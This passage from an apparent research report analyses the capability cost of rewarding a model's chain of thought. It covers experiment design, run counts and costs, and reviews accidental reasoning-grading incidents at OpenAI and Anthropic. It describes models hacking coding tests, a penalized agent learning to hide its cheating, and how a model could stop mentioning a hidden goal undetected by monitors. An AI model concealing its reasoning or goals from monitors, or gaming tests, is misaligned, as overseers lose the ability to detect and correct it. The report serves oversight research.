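1. Take one pretrained model and make several copies of it.
2. Train half of the copies with the outcome reward $R(y)$ alone and the other half with $R(y) + \lambda S(c)$. Use the same tasks and the same total compute for both groups, counting the compute that goes into building and running whatever produces $S(c)$.
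3. Put equal effort into choosing each group's training settings, such as the learning rate.
4. Check that nothing in the first group's reward depends on the reasoning.
5. Score every copy on tasks that neither reward covered, with tests that the model can't cheat.

The difference between the two groups' average scores is the performance gap $\Delta(C)$ at that amount of compute. Repeating the experiment with more and less compute would give the compute ratio $\rho$ as well. No frontier developer appears to have published such an experiment.

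### How many training runs it takes

Two runs with identical settings don't end at the same score, since the model samples different attempts each time. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the score between runs of the same kind, and $\delta$ the true difference between the two kinds. To detect that difference, a developer needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

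runs in each group. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If runs vary by 1 point and the true difference is 1 point, the developer needs 16 runs per group, or 32 in all.

| True difference | Runs per group if $\sigma$ = 1 point | Runs per group if $\sigma$ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 63 | 252 |
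| 1 point | 16 | 63 |
| 2 points | 4 | 16 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many runs are needed when that number is small. With one run of each kind and $\sigma$ at 1 point, the developer could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more. Most of the gains from step rewards in the mathematics studies were smaller than that.

Scores in some published experiments vary between runs by much more than a point. When Bakker and Anwar repaired the Qwen model that a monitor penalty had damaged, the share of problems it solved had a standard error of 1.6 points over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.6. With that much variation, detecting a one-point difference would take about 200 runs per group. Those five runs limited how far the model's outputs could change. Three runs without that limit had a standard error of 12 points, which implies a standard deviation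 of about 21. All of these runs started from a badly damaged model, so an undamaged model's scores on an ordinary benchmark may vary less.

Part of the variation comes from the scoring. Suppose a model answers 500 questions once each, with an 80% chance of getting each one right. Its score will vary by about 1.8 percentage points between runs, even though the model hasn't changed. Asking each question 16 times reduces this to under half a point, but requires 16 times as many answers.

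Developers don't publish what a frontier reinforcement learning run costs, but it can be roughly estimated. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading, the safety group Redwood Research guesses that the run behind GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. If producing a million tokens costs $5, as in the earlier pricing example, generating the attempts for one run costs $50 million, and 32 such runs cost $1.6 billion. At $1 per million tokens, the 32 runs cost $320 million. These figures exclude the cost of updating the weights and searching for good settings.

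For that money, the developer would learn the performance gap to within about 0.7 points either way. If the measured gap were 1 point, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 points. On a benchmark where each doubling of compute adds 6 points, that range corresponds to 1.04 to 1.2 times the compute. Where a doubling adds only 1 point, the range corresponds to 1.2 to 3.2 times the compute. Even this experiment could therefore leave the compute ratio quite uncertain.

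### Obstacles to a fair comparison

More runs reduce noise but not the error from a bad test. On the Python problems, Bakker and Anwar counted a solution as a hack if it failed a hidden test. A researcher with only the visible tests would have counted the hacks as successes and drawn the opposite conclusion about the repair.

| Damaged Qwen model | Hacks | Real solutions | Apparent success without the hidden test |
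|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 97.5% |
| After it | 26.6% | 48.6% | 75.2% |

The repair would seem to have lowered performance by 22 points, even though it raised the share of real solutions by 37 points. For the same reason, a reward on the reasoning can look harmful when it discourages cheating and helpful when it encourages well-hidden cheating.

Most researchers experiment on small models and short runs to save money. Redwood Research guesses that a recent OpenAI model's reinforcement learning used ten trillion tokens. Even 0.015% of that is 1.5 billion tokens, which Redwood thinks is plausibly more than was used in almost any published study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. Model size can also change the result. If small models learn less from outcome rewards than large ones do, as DeepSeek's early runs suggested, experiments on small models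 make step rewards look more necessary than they are for frontier models.

Short runs overstate the lasting cost if a reward on the reasoning mainly speeds up learning. Suppose two models start at 40% and would both level off at 60%. The model trained on outcomes closes 63% of its remaining gap to 60% every 1,000 steps, and the model with step rewards learns six times as fast.

| Training steps | Outcome reward only | With step rewards | Gap |
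|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45% | 57% | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 53% | 60% | 7 points |
| 3,000 | 59% | 60% | 1 point |
| 5,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

A study that stopped at 300 steps would find a gap of 12 points that a developer with a long run would never see. The saving in training compute would be real, but it should be counted in $\rho$, not in a claim about how good the final model can be. Real step rewards might also raise the final level by leading the model to solutions it would otherwise never find, but only a long run could show this. The early lead of Baker and colleagues' penalized agent is uncertain for a related reason, since the agent later learned to hide its cheating.

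Unequal tuning can produce a gap between equally good methods. Researchers usually try several versions of a new method and report the best, but run the baseline with standard settings. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten equally good versions will score about 1.5 points above average by luck. Rerunning the winning version from scratch removes this bias but takes more compute.

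Settings that seem unrelated to the question can also affect the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two reinforcement learning runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks, one with a KL penalty and one without. This penalty is a common term in the reward that discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point. The model trained with it gave a different account in its reasoning of what it was doing, while the other model's reasoning matched its behaviour. With only one run of each kind, the difference might be chance. But a developer comparing two groups that differed in both the KL penalty and $S(c)$ couldn't tell which had changed the reasoning.

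A clean baseline is also hard to find. Outcome rewards shape the reasoning even when $\lambda = 0$, and Pachocki and colleagues found that model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit habits from a predecessor whose reasoning had been scored. If both groups in the experiment start with those habits, the measured gap will be smaller than the effect of the scoring. A badly specified reward can also make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). A baseline trained on flawed tasks may therefore have lost some of the monitorability the developer hoped to keep.

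Substitutes also make the cost hard to measure. In the earlier example, a developer without a length penalty used 1.9 times as much compute for reasoning, but only 1.1 times as much once it had a good router. An experiment that only compared groups trained with and without $S(c)$ would measure the 1.9. Measuring the net cost requires a third group, trained without $S(c)$ but given the best available substitute, and someone has to decide when a substitute is good enough to count as the best.

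The total effect of all the rewards a developer might use is even harder to measure. Suppose a developer wants to test rewards for correct steps, passing a monitor, readability and brevity. It can do two training runs with each of the 16 possible combinations of these four rewards. Those 32 runs are enough to detect an average effect of 1 point for each reward, because every run helps to measure all four effects.

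Adding the four effects would give the right total only if the rewards didn't interfere with each other. They probably do, since a reward for brevity may remove steps that a reward for correct steps would have reinforced. Detecting a one-point change in one reward's effect when another is present takes four times as many runs as detecting a one-point effect of a single reward, or 128 in this design. At $50 million each, those runs would cost $6.4 billion.

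Companies with enough compute to run these experiments also have reasons to keep the results private. If a company reported that scoring the reasoning added 5 points, its competitors would know it was worth trying, and if it reported no gain, they could skip the experiment. OpenAI treats even the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research calls that scale the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account of its accidental grading.

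In a separate proposal, Redwood Research asks companies to publish evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method, and to have outsiders review it. It also asks for independently verified reports on whether new methods disproportionately increase what models can do without written reasoning. A company could meet these requests without revealing how much performance it had given up.

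### When companies graded the reasoning by accident

Companies have sometimes scored the chain of thought by accident, which comes close to a natural experiment. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for several released models. It found the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of error. According to Redwood Research's review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

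OpenAI then looked for damage to monitorability:

- It compared a grader that saw the reasoning with one that didn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that saw no reasoning but had slightly different prompts.
- It checked the models' scores on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.
- It trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no effect on that score. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
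- It ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, to see how much was needed to change properties such as how confident the text sounds. All but one of them affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the pressure still wasn't enough to change those properties.

Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, but it explains how these tests could have missed an effect. If changing the prompt makes graders disagree 3% of the time, comparing graders can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. Redwood also describes a case in which a model mentions a hidden goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader penalizes it only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitorability score stayed the same.

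All of these tests concern monitorability. Redwood's review mentions no comparison of the models' capability with and without the grading. OpenAI had the two versions of GPT-5.4 Instant needed for such a comparison, although one pair of runs would reveal only a fairly large difference.

Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents:

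| Models | What happened | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function | about 8% of episodes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An earlier, separate error did the same, mostly near the end of training | less than 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should avoid scoring the reasoning | not given |

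Redwood gives the 8% figure for Mythos Preview in this post and applies it to all three models in its later review of OpenAI's incident. It mentions no capability comparison here either.

Such a comparison might have found no benefit even if scoring the reasoning were very valuable. Suppose scoring it in every episode would raise a model's performance by 5 points, the gain is proportional to the share of episodes affected, and runs vary by 1 point. If 8% of episodes are affected, the gain is 0.4 points, and detecting it would take about 100 runs per group. If 1.5% are affected, the gain is 0.075 points, and detecting it would take about 2,800 runs per group.

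The accidental rewards were also far from the best available $S(c)$, on which the performance gap is based. OpenAI's graders happened to see the reasoning and seem to have made little use of it. A developer seeking capability gains would have designed a grader to look for valid steps or wasted effort. So if the affected models were no better than unaffected ones, that would be only weak evidence of how much a well-designed reward could add.

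The Anthropic incident suggests a better comparison. A reader's comment under Redwood's post quotes a description of the error, apparently Anthropic's, that limits it to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. Within these areas, the affected share of episodes must have been much higher than 8%. Anthropic could compare Mythos Preview's improvement on these tasks with its improvement on others, then do the same for a model trained without the error. Tasks improve at different rates for many reasons, but the second model would help separate those reasons from the effect of the grading. The comment proposes a similar comparison between task areas for how well the model controls its reasoning.

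Comparing one company's models with another's would be much less useful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimized against it. He suspects the models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, so training pressure on the answers also affects the reasoning, and he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. But the two companies' models also differ in data, size and almost everything else that affects capability.

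Outsiders can't easily tell which models have an unoptimized chain of thought. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept optimization pressure off its models' reasoning, but OpenAI later disclosed that there had been some. Any study that had used OpenAI's models as its unoptimized group would have needed revision.

Developers can check their own training runs fairly easily. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. If 8% of all samples wrongly include the reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is over 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is only 1%. A more thorough check would be to rewrite the reasoning in many attempts, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to set up a process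 that reliably catches faulty training tasks. That is trivial compared with the cost of the training runs in the ideal experiment.

### Whether there is a fixed exchange rate

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* provides evidence that capability and monitorability do not trade off at a fixed rate. If they did, researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the rate once on cheap models, then using it to calculate how much capability a developer would lose for the level of monitorability it wanted.

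In the study, researchers trained two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The training data covered mathematics, code, science or instruction following (such as writing a text that meets a list of constraints), or a mixture of these. At intervals, the researchers measured performance and monitorability. They measured monitorability mainly by adding hints to questions and computing the monitor's g-mean squared.

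Performance rose throughout training in most cases, but monitorability mostly rose early and then levelled off. Averaged over both models, training on mathematics raised the monitorability score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps. By step 800, the score was 0.04 below that peak. Comparing the start of the run with step 300 would therefore suggest that capability and monitorability improve together, but comparing step 300 with step 800 could suggest that they conflict.

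The relationship also depended on the model and the task. In the 1.5B model, better performance went with better monitorability in mathematics but often with worse monitorability elsewhere. In the 4B model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Other changes to training moved the two in different combinations:

| Change in the 1.5B model's mathematics training | Performance | Monitorability score |
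|---|---|---|
| Limit on response length raised from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens | slightly better | 0.36 → 0.29 |
| Hard problems instead of easy ones | much worse | 0.39 → 0.21 |

Raising the length limit seems to trade capability against monitorability. Training on hard problems made both worse, probably because the model rarely found a correct answer and so had little to learn from. Instruction-following data could improve monitorability. The 1.5B model reached a peak score of 0.42 in a mixed run without this data, and adding a stage of training on instruction following alone raised the peak to 0.57. The same step raised the 4B model's peak from 0.54 to 0.64. But when the 1.5B model trained only on instruction following, its performance on other tasks fell substantially.

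Despite these results, a developer may still have to choose. A model can improve in both respects while its training still has room for easy improvements, and the conflict appears only when none remain. Models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters trained for 800 steps are probably far from that point, while a frontier developer that has tuned its training for years may be closer to it.

Every run in the study also had $\lambda = 0$. The differences came from data and response length, so they show how much an unoptimized chain of thought can vary, not what scoring the reasoning would add. Most of the monitorability tests work by changing the prompt, so a model might score well because it is sensitive to the prompt, even if its reasoning has little influence on the answer. The most monitorable models did attend more to the prompt, and their answers tended to attend less to the reasoning. The researchers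 checked this by altering the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed to match. The two measures agreed on most tasks for the 4B model, but less consistently for the 1.5B model.

Token savings don't have a fixed exchange rate either. Bakker and Anwar took one compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B, applied the same extra stage of training with $\epsilon = 1$, and measured the effect on three benchmarks:

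| Benchmark | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings given up | Recovered per 1% of savings given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 19.8% | 2.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 17.8% | 2.4% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 27.5% | 0.9% |

The same training produced about three times as much monitorability per token on GPQA as on AIME. This may be partly because the extra stage used GPQA questions, so the method worked best on the kind of problem used in training. For a product that handles many kinds of task, the average monitorability gained per token would depend on the mix of tasks.

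### What researchers have guessed

With so little measurement, a few people have guessed. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post that accompanies a paper on policy options, reports an informal survey of people who work on technical AI safety. They estimated how much more efficient AI would be if it reasoned in vectors instead of text when artificial general intelligence arrives, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The median of their median estimates was a factor of 10, with huge variance between respondents.

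This guess is based on the respondents' judgement, not on an experiment. According to the post, nobody can know the true figure until a model that reasons without text outperforms the best models that reason in text. The guess is also about a complete change of architecture, so it isn't an estimate of the cost of leaving $S(c)$ out of the reward.

A tenfold ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how performance depends on compute. By the earlier formula, it equals a gap of $s \log_2 10$, or about $3.3\,s$, where $s$ is the number of points that each doubling of compute adds. The gap is 20 points on a benchmark that gains 6 points per doubling, and 3.3 points on one that gains 1. The post's guess is that companies could not resist an efficiency gain of more than about three times, even if they tried to coordinate. The respondents' median is well above that level, but their answers vary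 so widely that the true figure could easily be above or below it.

Other published numbers measure different things. The ratio of 2 to 10 implied by Kahn's report on looped transformers also concerns architecture, and the monitorability tax that OpenAI described comes from running a smaller model for longer. Redwood Research's review gives probabilities, such as a 3% chance that the accidental grading taught OpenAI's models to stop mentioning misaligned goals, but these concern what a monitor might miss.

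There seems to be no comparable survey of rewards on the reasoning. The closest is an estimate by Setlur and colleagues, based on earlier experiments with small models and mathematics problems, that automatically labelled step rewards usually brought gains of 1 to 2%. They then reported a larger gain with their own method, which shows how quickly a better reward can change such an estimate.
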